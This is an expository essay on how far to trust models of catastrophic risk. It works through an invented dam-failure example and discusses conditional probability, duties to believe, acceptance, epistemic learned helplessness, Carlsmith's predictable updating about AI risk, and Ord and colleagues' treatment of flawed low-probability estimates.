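# Trusting and Doubting Models of Catastrophic Risk

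## The question and the terms it needs

A model of catastrophic risk is a structured account of how a disaster could happen, such as a calculation of an asteroid's path or an argument that people will lose control of advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and companies use these models to decide which dangers deserve money and attention. It is hard to know how far to trust them because the worst disasters are rare or have never happened, so there is no long record of cases to compare them with. Two questions about trust come up repeatedly, and a small invented example shows how they differ.

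Marta looks after an old earth dam above a town. She has built a computer model of how water seeps through the ground beneath it, and the model gives a 90 percent chance that the dam will fail this spring, when snowmelt fills the reservoir. She has checked the model for weeks and found nothing wrong. Her colleague Tom doubts it because her figures for how easily water passes through the ground all come from three boreholes on the left bank, and the right bank may be quite different. Tom has no evidence that the dam is strong, only a reason to think that Marta's number could be wrong.

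Marta wants to know whether she must believe her model. She cannot find a mistake in it, but she knows that people often miss their own mistakes, and 90 percent seems a lot to believe on the basis of a computer file. Tom wants to know whether his doubt makes the dam any safer. It does not change the dam itself, because the clay is as strong as it was before he spoke, but it might change how probable he, Marta and the town ought to think a failure is. Even that is not obvious, because the ground on the right bank could be better or worse than the ground on the left.

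People easily confuse these questions because both concern trust in the same model. But someone could hold both that Marta need not believe the 90 percent and that Tom's doubt gives the town no reason to relax. Philosophers would call Tom's reason undercutting, because it attacks the support for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion open. A survey that found solid rock under the dam would instead provide a rebutting reason, since it would give people reason to think the dam will hold.

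### What counts as a model

Scientists use many things as models, including equations, written descriptions, imaginary objects, and wood or metal objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, some philosophers hold that anything can be a model. For catastrophes, it is useful to define a model broadly, as any structured account that derives an outcome from assumptions.

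Marta could have worked on paper, using a formula that compares the water pressure under the dam with the pressure the clay can bear. That would be a calculation, and its accuracy would depend on the formula and her measurements. Her computer program is a simulation. It divides the ground into small blocks and works out the flow from each block to the next, so its results also depend on whether the blocks are small enough and the code is right. Simulations let scientists get answers from equations that nobody can solve by hand, but a computer run covers only some of the values the inputs might take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* quotes the philosopher Eric Winsberg, who observes that the results "are not automatically reliable" and that deciding which ones are takes a good deal of expertise.

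A model need not contain numbers. Marta might argue that the snowmelt will fill the reservoir, that a full reservoir will push water through the foundation faster than the clay can withstand, that nobody will open the gates in time, and that the dam will therefore fail. If one premise in this chain is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, although the dam may still fail for another reason. Or she might write a scenario, a detailed story that runs from a warm week in March, through muddy water seeping out at the foot of the dam, to a breach on a particular night. The story leads to the breach only if each event in it happens and has the effect she describes.

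Some models are meant to show how something could happen, not to estimate its probability. In ecology, the simplest equations for predators and their prey do not describe any real population accurately, but they show how a certain pattern of growth and decline could arise. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. A scenario of a dam failure may also be a how-possibly explanation, in which case Marta need believe at most that the dam can fail in this way.

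In every case, someone must still infer what is true of the dam from what is true in the model. That inference can be wrong even when the model is a careful copy of the real thing. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through a tank cannot multiply the resistance they measure by a hundred to get the ship's resistance, because the relation between the two is complicated and has to be studied separately. In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) use "model-land" to mean the place where all of a model's assumptions hold. They advise people making real-world decisions to rely on their best estimates of real quantities rather than on what is optimal in model-land.

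### Degrees of belief, X and A

Marta's 90 percent can be read as a credence, or degree of belief, which is how strongly a person believes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes one way to give the number a meaning, by connecting it with betting. A person whose credence in the dam's failure is 0.9 should find it acceptable to pay up to $90 for a ticket worth $100 if the dam fails. The connection is loose, since Marta may well refuse a ticket that she could collect on only if the town were under water. But the betting picture shows why credences have to fit together. An engineer with a credence of 0.75 that the dam will fail and 0.30 that it will not would pay $105 for two tickets, one on each outcome. Exactly one ticket would pay $100, so the engineer would lose $5 whether or not the dam failed.

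Let X be the catastrophe, here the failure of the dam this spring, and let A be the claim that the model is sound. P(X) is the overall probability of the catastrophe, taking into account the chance that the model is wrong. P(X|A), read as "the probability of X given A", is the conditional probability that the dam fails this spring, assuming the model is sound. The usual formula divides the probability that X and A are both true by the probability of A.

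P(X|A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

Suppose Marta imagines a hundred equally probable scenarios. The model is sound in 80 of them, and the dam fails in 72 of those 80, so her P(X|A) is 72/80, or 0.9. Tom also imagines a hundred, but the model is sound in only 20 of his, and the dam fails in 18 of those. His P(X|A) is 18/20, which is also 0.9. The two engineers agree on how likely the dam is to fail if the model is sound, but they disagree on how likely the model is to be sound. The figure of 0.9 contains no information about the scenarios in which the model is unsound, 20 for Marta and 80 for Tom.

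The notation comes from *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), who were more interested in reassuring models than alarming ones. They imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is P(X|A), not P(X), because no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself flawed. The physicist Lisa Randall similarly remarked that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much larger than the predicted risk, a point that *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies to particle colliders. To calculate P(X), one averages the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound and the chance if it is not, weighting each by how probable that case is.

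Marta also had an opinion about the dam before she built her model. She knew its age and roughly how often dams of its type fail, and she had seen damp patches at its foot. Suppose her background probability, the one based on everything except the model, was a 1 percent chance of failure for the coming spring. The rule that credences must fit together does not determine this figure. Subjective Bayesians allow any starting credences that follow the rule, so on their view two careful engineers could start from different figures without either making a mistake. Objective Bayesians also require starting credences to be free from bias.

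In these terms, Marta is asking whether her P(X) has to be 0.9, or close to it, because her P(X|A) is 0.9. Tom is asking what should happen to P(X) when P(A) goes down.

To judge whether a model is "sound", Ord and his co-authors ask whether it is adequate, meaning that it can predict the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. They don't require every assumption to be true, because hardly any model would qualify. Marta's model, for example, treats the clay as uniform, which no clay is. If A meant that every assumption in the model was true, its probability would be zero from the start. Adequacy depends on the purpose. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but useless for the orbitals of electrons. A climate model that gets the global temperature right may be adequate for some questions but not for how future people will live, which depends on local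 temperature and rainfall. Similarly, Marta's model could be sound for predicting whether the dam will fail this spring but not for predicting which night.

A model can fall short in its theory, in how its builder applies that theory to the case, or in its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. To apply it, astronomers choose values for positions, speeds and masses, and decide whether they can leave out the other planets. Then they calculate the asteroid's path. Tom doesn't dispute the theory of how water moves through soil, or Marta's code. His worry about the boreholes concerns the application, but it is also a worry about A, because the model is sound only if all three parts are good enough.

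### Believing, accepting and acting

In everyday speech, people believe a claim or don't, with no number attached. *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, from the Rebus Community, uses the Lockean thesis as one way to connect such beliefs with credences. On this thesis, believing a claim means having a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold were 0.95 and Marta's credence that the dam was going to fail were 0.9, she would not believe that it was going to fail, even though she would consider it very likely.

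Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes accepting a claim as taking it as a premise in practical reasoning and action, which a person can do without believing it. In Soter's example, a lawyer accepts that her client is innocent while she is trying the case, even though the evidence has convinced her that he is guilty. She need not accept it at brunch with her friends. *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (Bratman, 1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one setting and not in another. Tom, for example, might have to write the town's evacuation plan. The plan needs a date and a height for the flood wave, so he accepts that the dam will fail in April while he writes it, and stops accepting this when he returns to his review of Marta's model. On the standard view that Soter starts from, people can choose what to accept but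 not what to believe, because belief forms more or less automatically in response to evidence.

Acting on a possibility also does not require believing that it will happen. The company that runs the dam might lower the reservoir because of a 5 percent chance of failure, even if nobody there believes the dam will fail, because losing some electricity is far less bad than flooding a town. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a degree of belief by a person's willingness to act on a claim, but this means acting to satisfy one's preferences, and the company's decision depends heavily on how strongly it prefers losing electricity to flooding the town. An outsider who sees the water level drop cannot tell from that alone how likely anyone thinks a failure is.

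### What Marta must believe and what she must do

"Must she believe her model?" is also ambiguous because "must" can refer to an epistemic or a practical obligation. An epistemic obligation concerns what a person's evidence requires her to believe. A practical obligation, which may come from morality or from her own interests, concerns what she should do, such as what to investigate and whom to tell.

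The two can conflict even over a single belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) discusses a man with cancer who has read that patients are much more likely to survive if they firmly believe they will. He has a practical reason to believe he will recover, but he knows his evidence for it is insufficient. Marta may also have practical reasons to believe the dam is fine, since both she and her manager would be happier if she did, but those reasons are not evidence about the clay.

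The best-known case in this literature is a story of negligence that the mathematician W. K. Clifford told in 1877. A shipowner suspects that his old ship is unsound, talks himself out of the suspicion because repairs would be expensive, sells the tickets, and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford thought the shipowner would have been guilty even if the ship had arrived safely. The shipowner failed epistemically by believing something his evidence did not support, and practically by sending passengers to sea without an inspection. Clifford held that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always morally wrong as well as unreasonable. To get from unreasonable to morally wrong, he needs the further premise that people have a moral duty to meet their epistemic obligations, which requires its own argument.

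Without that premise, a person can meet either obligation and fail the other. Marta could form the credence her evidence supports and tell nobody. Or she could call the company, have someone drill on the right bank and help the town prepare, while being more certain of her 90 percent than three boreholes allow. Ord and his co-authors hold that when a risk threatens a great many lives, it is "not only rational but morally imperative" to examine it in some detail. A duty to investigate would apply to Tom as much as to Marta, before either of them knew what to believe. It is also easier to make sense of than a duty to believe, because people can decide to drill a hole but perhaps cannot decide to have a credence. Some philosophers reply that people control their beliefs indirectly, for instance through the evidence they look for.

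### Why catastrophes make this hard

A weather forecaster who announces a 70 percent chance of rain on a hundred days can check the forecasts by counting how many of those days were wet. Thompson and Smith, quoted in *Modelling for Decisions II* (2019), call tasks like this "weather-like" because they offer many opportunities to test a model's output against what happened. Most catastrophes offer few or none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), in a comparison with the risks of AI, notes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and have to come from experts' qualitative judgements. It adds that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself one of the options.

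A short record also makes it hard to know what a model has left out. Marta's program doesn't include landslides. If half a hillside slid into the reservoir, the conditions under which she calculated her 90 percent would no longer exist, and a small correction would not be enough. Thompson and Smith, quoted in Curry (2019), write that until the outcome is in, expert judgement has to be the final arbiter of whether a model's assumptions hold well enough. At the dam, that judgement has to come from Marta and Tom.

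Marta also cannot run a second trial. If the dam fails, that is some evidence for her model, but one failure cannot show whether the right figure was 90 percent or 40. If the dam holds, her model may have been wrong, or it may have been sound and the one-in-ten outcome happened. If a catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to check the forecast even this far.

If the company heeds the warning and lowers the reservoir, and the dam stands all spring, some people in the town will conclude that Marta was wrong, when her warning may have saved them. William James, who answered Clifford in 1896, wrote about cases in which believing something helps make it true, as the cancer patient's confidence might. But a warning can help make itself false if people act on it. It helps to state X conditionally, as the claim that the dam will fail this spring if the reservoir fills as usual. Lowering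 the water then leaves the claim untested. Still, nobody can observe what a full reservoir would have done, so when Marta next warns the town, she and her critics will disagree about whether her last warning was right.

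## Arguments about whether having a model obliges belief

Marta has to form an opinion about the dam before the snow melts, but the best-known philosophical rules about belief only tell people what not to believe. Clifford's rule, for example, forbids believing anything on insufficient evidence. He also applied it to what people do over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people must look for evidence, stay open to more of it and consider what others offer them. He criticised anyone who deliberately avoids books and company that might challenge their assumptions. Under his rule, Marta may believe that the dam will fail only if her evidence is good enough, and she has to listen to Tom. But she can follow the rule fully while she keeps drilling and reading and never comes to a view.

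Following Clifford's rule strictly could leave Marta without views on anything. Peter Van Inwagen's *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* describes this objection, which various philosophers have raised. Someone could ask Marta for evidence that the laboratory tested her clay properly, then that its instruments work, and eventually that her senses are reliable or that the future will resemble the past. Nobody seems able to provide that last kind of evidence. To be usable, the rule therefore needs a standard for when evidence is sufficient, and people who agree with Clifford can still disagree about whether Marta's is.

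Evidentialists such as Richard Feldman and Earl Conee hold that beliefs should fit the evidence, which could be read as requiring belief as well as forbidding it. In *An argument for moral evidentialism*, Weber (2024) states the central principle as a duty to believe only what one's evidence suggests, which is still a prohibition. Feldman's view also requires some beliefs. As Ichikawa (2022) explains in *You Ought to Have Known*, it implies that people who consider a question ought to believe an answer if their evidence makes it even slightly more likely than not.

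Feldman seems to mean something quite weak by "believe". Ichikawa uses the word for a firmer commitment, and says he does not and should not believe that a die will land below six, although the chance is about 83 percent. If Marta's evidence made a dam failure 75 percent likely, Feldman would have her believe that the dam will fail and Ichikawa would not. They could still agree about the dam and about how strongly the evidence supports a failure. Asking what credence Marta should have is often clearer.

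### Whether it can be a mistake not to believe

Nelson (2010), in *We Have No Positive Epistemic Duties*, argues that there are things people ought not to believe, but nothing they ought to believe on purely epistemic grounds. His main argument is that anyone's evidence supports far more claims than they could believe. Marta's borehole records support thousands of claims about which clay layers are thicker than others. She does nothing wrong by having no opinion on most of them, so she can't be obliged to believe everything her evidence supports.

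Ichikawa accepts that people need not believe everything they are in a position to know. In his example, Rohan is searching a chest of drawers for a lost necklace. He glances into a drawer that contains his father's journal, sees that the necklace isn't there, and pays no attention to the journal. A moment later, he has no belief about whether the journal is in the drawer, although he could easily have answered if asked. Ichikawa thinks this is fine because Rohan was not wondering about the journal and had no reason to. Ichikawa therefore proposes a narrower duty, that people who consider a question and are in a position to know the answer ought to believe it. He also suggests a stronger version that covers questions they should be considering.

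Nelson holds that an epistemic duty must depend only on a person's epistemic circumstances, which do not include what Rohan is looking for. Ichikawa replies that a mistake can be epistemic even if practical matters determine when someone is in a position to make it. This reply seems right, and it matters for Marta, who has been thinking about the dam for weeks. By Nelson's argument, she need not have opinions about every layer of clay, but it does not follow that she can ignore good evidence about the dam. The stronger duty might also apply to a manager who has read her report and refuses to think about it.

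Ichikawa's main example in support of a duty to believe is deliberately trivial. Egerton sits in a park and watches a dog walk past on a leash. When his partner later asks whether he saw any dogs, he sincerely answers that he doesn't know, because his memory might have failed him or the animal might have been a disguised pig. Egerton has believed nothing false, but he has clearly made a mistake. Nobody is worse off, so the mistake doesn't seem to be a moral one. This is a problem for Wrenn's *Why There are no Epistemic Duties*, which holds that supposed epistemic duties are really moral duties. The two kinds of duty are harder to separate in the dam example, where someone who ignored good evidence would also be wronging the people in the town.

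Simion (2023), in *Resistance to evidence and the duty to believe*, defends a more general duty to form a belief when one has sufficient and undefeated evidence for it. Evidence is undefeated, roughly, when nothing else the person is in a position to know takes its support away. One of her examples is a detective who finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the murder weapon and his written confession, but cannot bring himself to believe that the butler, who is his friend, is a murderer. Another is Neda, who suspends belief whenever reliable experts say that vaccines are safe, because scientists sometimes get things wrong.

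William Alston and Alvin Plantinga object that people can't have a duty to believe anything, because they don't control their beliefs, according to a summary by Wrenn quoted in *The Duty to Object* (2018). The argument would also rule out Clifford's prohibition. Simion replies that lungs that fail to take up oxygen from good air are malfunctioning, although nobody chooses how their lungs work. She thinks a mind that fails to take up easily available evidence is malfunctioning in the same way, even if prejudice makes the person unable to do better. A critic could agree that such a mind is malfunctioning but deny that the person has broken a duty, since lungs can malfunction without anyone breaking a duty.

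Simion's account helps to distinguish Tom's objection from Neda's. For her, a defeater is a fact that a person is in a position to know and that lowers the support some evidence gives to a conclusion. Tom's point about the boreholes may well qualify, because it is a specific reason to think that Marta's figures do not represent the whole foundation. Neda's point applies equally to anything any scientist says, so it gives her no particular reason to doubt the safety of vaccines. Simion allows that people are sometimes justified in rejecting good evidence, for instance if everyone they have reason to trust has told them the opposite.

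Philosophers who accept duties to believe disagree about when those duties apply. In *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*, Simion contrasts her principle with one from Stewart Cohen, who holds that a person ought to believe something only if they are attending to it. Under Cohen's principle, the manager who refuses to think about the report violates no duty to believe, although he may violate other duties. In *We have positive epistemic duties*, McGrath (2025) tries to derive duties to believe from the prohibitions that philosophers like Nelson already accept. If the mayor believes the dam is safe and a survey then finds a large cavity under it, she ought to stop believing that it is safe. McGrath argues that in some such cases the right way to do this involves coming to believe that it is not safe.

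These replies make it plausible that failing to believe can be a mistake, but they don't show that Marta is making one if she doubts that the dam will fail. Simion's detective has a signed confession, and Egerton saw the dog. Marta has a computer model that has a known weakness in its data and that nobody has tested against a real failure. Ichikawa's duty requires her to be in a position to know that the dam will fail, and she isn't. Simion deliberately leaves open how much evidence is sufficient.

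### What a model commits its holder to

If Marta has followed the calculation and found no fault in it, the model alone obliges her to accept the conditional claim that the dam will probably fail if the model is sound. Ichikawa mentions a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts a premise, accepts that a conclusion follows from it, and stays completely open-minded about the conclusion. That makes no sense if the tortoise is certain of the premise and certain that the conclusion follows. Marta can avoid the tortoise's mistake without believing that the dam will fail, because she can doubt that the model is sound.

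Her doubt has to be large enough, though. The dam cannot be less likely to fail than it is to fail with the model also being sound, so her credences must satisfy this inequality:

P(X) ≥ P(X|A) × P(A)

Marta puts P(A) at 80 percent and P(X|A) at 90 percent, so her overall probability of failure must be at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If she said 50 percent instead, she would be willing to pay $72 for a ticket that pays $100 if the model is sound and the dam fails. She would also sell, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if the dam fails for any reason. The two trades would leave her $22 short, and she could never recover it, because whenever she collected on the ticket she bought, she would owe the same amount on the one she sold. She would therefore lose at least $22 whatever happened.

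She can repair this by raising her probability that the dam will fail or by lowering her probability that the model is sound, and the inequality doesn't determine which she should do. To keep her background probability of 1 percent, she could give the model at most a 1.1 percent chance of being sound, which is severe doubt about a model she has checked for weeks. But severe doubt is sometimes correct. If her program had shown water flowing uphill, she would have been right to blame the program without knowing where the mistake was.

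Someone can think every premise of a verbal argument more likely than not and still think its conclusion very unlikely. Marta's verbal argument had three premises, about the snowmelt, the clay and the gates. If she is 90 percent confident of each, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30 percent, so she must think the dam at least 70 percent likely to fail. If she is only 60 percent confident of each, the three chances of error add up to more than 100 percent. Her confidence in the premises then sets no minimum on how likely she must think failure is, because the premises might be false in different circumstances and so never all be true together.

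### The existence of a model as evidence

Most people in the town cannot check Marta's calculations. They know only that a competent engineer has a persuasive model in which the dam fails. That can be evidence of danger, and its strength depends on how much more likely such a model would be to exist if the danger were real than if it were not.

A member of the town council might start with a 5 percent probability that the dam will fail. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that someone would produce a persuasive model of failure if the dam were going to fail, and a 60 percent chance that someone would do so even if it were not. Of 1,000 dams like this one, she would expect 50 to fail. Forty of those 50 would have a persuasive model of failure, and so would 570 of the 950 that stand. So 40 of the 610 dams with a persuasive model would fail, or about 6.6 percent. Learning that Marta's model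 exists should therefore raise the councillor's estimate from 5 percent to about 6.6 percent.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. The background odds of failure are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. The councillor multiplies them by 80/60 and gets 4 to 57. How much the news changes her odds depends only on the ratio of the two percentages. If persuasive models appeared for only 5 percent of the dams that were going to stand, the same news would raise her estimate from 5 percent to about 46 percent. She would need a ratio of 19 to reach 50 percent.

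It is hard to estimate how often people produce persuasive models of disasters that are not going to happen. If the company had paid an engineer to find some way for the dam to fail, the engineer would probably find one whether or not the dam was going to fail. The economist Tyler Cowen has remarked that destruction is easy to describe, which is another reason to put this figure high. But if many competent engineers had tried to model a failure and only Marta had succeeded, the councillor would also have to take the unsuccessful attempts into account. By the councillor's own figures, 10 of the 390 dams without a persuasive model will fail, so she should lower her probability to about 2.6 percent if she learned that nobody had one.

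On Simion's definition, a fact that someone is in a position to know is evidence for a claim if it raises the claim's probability given the rest of their evidence. Marta's model therefore gives the councillor some evidence that the dam will fail, but a rise of 1.6 percentage points is far from sufficient for believing it. Marta has much more evidence because she can see what went into the model. She should not also count the model's existence as evidence, because she would be counting the borehole data twice. If she wants stronger evidence, she could use the model to predict how much water will seep out at the foot of the dam next month, and then measure it. A surprising prediction that came true would be far stronger evidence for the model than the model's persuasiveness is.

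### Using a model without believing it

When Tom wrote the evacuation plan, he accepted that the dam would fail in April, although he didn't believe it. This use of "accept" comes largely from two philosophers who were working on different problems, and only one of them offers much help with a case like Tom's.

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen argued that accepting a theory means believing only that it is right about everything observable, and committing to work within it. A physicist can therefore accept a theory about electrons without being sure that electrons exist, because electrons are not observable in van Fraassen's sense. Marta has much less freedom to withhold belief, because a dam failure is easy to observe. If she accepted her model in his sense, she would already believe what it implies about the dam.

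L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes belief, a disposition to feel that something is true, from acceptance, a policy of using it as a premise. Since people can choose what to accept, the objection about control doesn't defeat duties to accept, even if it defeats duties to believe. The town could reasonably require Tom to plan for a failure whatever he feels about the clay. Cohen also held that people who accept some premises are committed to accepting whatever they know follows from them. If Tom accepts Marta's assumptions for the plan, he has to accept the flood as well.

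Acceptance has no degrees, which is a weakness here. Tom's plan treats the flood as certain, but the model gave it a 90 percent chance, and he thinks the real chance may be much lower. This does no harm in an evacuation plan, whose only purpose is to cover a flood. But if somebody copied the premise into the company's budget, the company could spend everything it had on a flood that will probably not happen. A probability would work better for the budget.

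### Refusing to be moved by arguments

The councillor might decide that she is a poor judge of engineering arguments and should ignore them. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a similar policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the essay that named it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped changing his mind only after reading other fringe historians. They were almost as convincing, but their theories could not all be true, since Noah's flood cannot have been a memory both of Atlantis and of a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and chose to accept what professors of archaeology believed.

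His policy for such subjects is to agree that an argument makes complete sense and then not change his mind. He justifies this with the councillor's reasoning. If a false argument in some field would sound just as convincing to him as a true one, the ratio is 1, and a convincing argument should not change his probability. This is correct as long as the ratio really is 1, but the councillor's figures of 80 and 60 would require her to change her probability a little.

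Alexander uses the policy sparingly himself, mostly for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for 99 percent of people 99 percent of the time, because anyone who acts on every argument they cannot answer is defenseless against fraudsters and extremists. He observes that even very clever people take only some ideas seriously. He has never heard a coherent reply to the doomsday argument, which infers from the number of people born so far that humanity is likely to end fairly soon, but he has never met anyone who fully accepts it and lives accordingly.

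Alexander admits that the main drawback of this defence is that only people who lack it can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine. The defence also protects whatever a person already believes. He notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird.

Someone who ignores every argument about a catastrophe still needs a background probability from somewhere, and it may not be small. Alexander describes his policy as refusing to admit even the slightest possibility that the other person is right. A ratio of 1 does not justify that, because it would leave the councillor's probability at 5 percent, and a 5 percent chance of losing the town is a good reason to inspect the dam.

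The policy also works best when there is someone reliable to defer to. Alexander praises doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until repeated trials and reviews have confirmed them. His gullible reader of history can defer to archaeologists, and the councillor can defer to dam engineers. The policy is therefore more compatible with Simion's duty than it first appears, since Neda's mistake is to reject the experts and trust her own research. With a new kind of catastrophe, however, there may be no repeated trials, and the people who know the subject best may be the ones making the alarming argument.

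Clifford would have objected to a deliberate refusal to listen. But his shipowner suppressed a doubt because repairs were expensive, while a person who has tested their own judgement in some field and found it worthless has evidence for refusing to listen. The councillor can't claim the same excuse unless she has reason to think she is as easily fooled about dams as Alexander was about Velikovsky.

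### Expecting to be more worried later

Someone who isn't persuaded by an argument now may still expect later events to persuade them. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith argues that this expectation should already affect what they believe. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about a catastrophe from advanced AI each time a more impressive system appeared, even when they had expected such a system. He thought that if they could predict becoming more worried, they should have been more worried beforehand.

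The argument rests on a rule that present credence should equal the expected value of future credence. The rule follows from the same arithmetic as the councillor's example. Before she learns whether anyone has a persuasive model of failure, she thinks there is a 61 percent chance that someone has, in which case she will go to about 6.6 percent, and a 39 percent chance that nobody has, in which case she will go to about 2.6 percent. The average of those two figures, weighted by how likely each is, is 5 percent, exactly where she started. It has to be, because the 40 failing dams with a model and the 10 without one make up the original 50. For any piece of evidence E that might arrive:

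P(X) = P(E) × P(X|E) + P(not E) × P(X|not E)

If she will adopt P(X|E) when E occurs and P(X|not E) when it does not, then the right-hand side is the average of her possible future credences.

Carlsmith imagines someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so their overall probability should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 percent. But GPT-6 is far away and feels unreal, so when they guess at their future reaction they say 20 percent instead of 50, and get an overall probability of 18 percent. They would then agree in advance that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, they will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. By then, they will think the ticket is worth $50.

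Carlsmith found this mistake in his own work. In 2021 he put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the probability that people would build the relevant kind of advanced system by then at 65 percent. Together, the figures implied that once such systems existed he would, on average, put the risk at about 8 percent. But when he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be considerably more frightened than an 8 percent risk would warrant.

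Carlsmith's argument, in short, is that someone who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now. This holds only if "expects" refers to the average of the levels of worry they might have later, not the most likely level. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a person in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. If there is, it has a 10 percent chance of being big enough to kill them. Their probability of dying is 8 percent, and they know it will probably rise to 10 percent when they pass the place where the sign would have been. They should not raise their estimate now, because the 20 percent chance of seeing the sign and dropping to zero balances the likely rise. The example only works if they can't hear how big the waterfall is from a distance.

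The rule also limits the chance a person can give to a large rise in their credence. If Marta's credence is 1 percent and she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it will later reach 2 percent, that possibility alone adds 1.2 percent to the average, which is more than her current credence. In general, a person should give no more than a 1 in *x* chance to their credence reaching *x* times its current level. Carlsmith applies this to people who put the risk from AI below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument. If they think there is a 10 percent chance that one will, and that they would then go above 1 percent, they should already be above one in a thousand. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99 percent sure of disaster should give at most a 1 percent chance to their credence ever falling to 99 percent.

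This reasoning only requires people's present view to agree with the reactions they foresee and trust. It does not determine how worried they should be when they see GPT-6 or a full reservoir. Someone who is confident that they will be calm when they see the full reservoir can consistently be calm today.

The rule fails when a person has good reason not to trust their future judgement. Carlsmith's example is someone with a phobia of flying who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They should not adopt that estimate in advance. He admits that fear of AI might be like this too, and calls it a judgement call, although he generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more. In some experiments, people judge an event more likely after imagining it, which gives some reason for caution about that trust. The rule also fails if a person will lose evidence.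 If Marta expects to forget about the damp patches at the foot of the dam, she may expect to be less worried in ten years, but that is no reason to be less worried today.

The rule also fails for deadly catastrophes, because the person may not survive to have a later credence. Everyone alive below the waterfall will be certain that it didn't kill them. The passengers can predict this from upstream, but it should not comfort them, because the average has to include the futures in which they drown.

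Finally, the rule assumes that people have already worked out how they would respond to every piece of evidence, which nobody has done. Carlsmith imagines someone being pestered for the probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, and a moment later one in 10^40. They have broken the rule by a wide margin, but only because they had never thought about the question. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5 percent estimate soon after publishing it. By the rule, he should have thought such a change less than 50 percent likely. He was unsure whether new evidence justified the change, and decided it was best "to just say oops" and correct the number.

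## How doubt about a model changes the probability of the outcome

Tom's worry about the boreholes lowers P(A), the probability that Marta's model is sound. Its effect on P(X), the overall probability that the dam fails, also depends on how likely the dam is to fail if her model is wrong. Marta's credences imply that P(X) is at least 72 percent, but that minimum counts only the scenarios in which her model is sound and the dam fails.

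A full count adds the scenarios in which the model is unsound and the dam fails anyway:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, each term is a product, which gives the formula that Ord and colleagues use:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|not A) is the probability of catastrophe if the model is unsound. We can call it the fallback probability, because people would fall back on it if they learned that the model was unsound.

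Marta's model is unsound in 20 of her hundred scenarios. If the dam held in all 20, her overall probability of failure would be 72 percent, and if it failed in all 20, it would be 92 percent. Tom has 80 such scenarios, so his overall probability could be anything from 18 to 98 percent. The less he trusts the model, the more his answer depends on the fallback probability, which he has to get from outside the model.

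Suppose they agree on a fallback probability of 2 percent. Marta's overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2, or 72.4 percent, and Tom's is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8, or 19.6 percent. Doubt moves the overall probability away from the model's figure and towards the fallback, so Tom's is lower than Marta's because the fallback is below the model's 90 percent. If the model had put the chance of failure at one in a million, the same doubt would have raised Tom's overall probability to about 1.6 percent.

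### Very small risks

The formula makes the biggest difference when a model's own probability is tiny. Ord and colleagues suppose that their imaginary report, which puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, looks very solid, so they give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. They think the catastrophe is unlikely even if the report is flawed, so they put its probability in that case at one in a thousand too.

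Among a billion reports like this, each about a different catastrophe, a million would be flawed. The catastrophe would happen in a thousand of those million cases, and in about one of the 999 million cases where the report was sound. That makes 1,001 catastrophes in a billion cases, or just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the reported figure of one in a billion. If one of these catastrophes did happen, the report about it would almost certainly be flawed.

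Some reports conclude that a catastrophe is impossible. That makes P(X|A) zero, but P(X) can still be above zero because such a report might be wrong.

An extra 0.001 percentage points from possible flaws in a model would double a risk of 0.001 percent but barely change a risk of 10 percent. Ord and colleagues think the stakes matter too, so an additional one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the event would kill a billion people, but not if it is a house fire.

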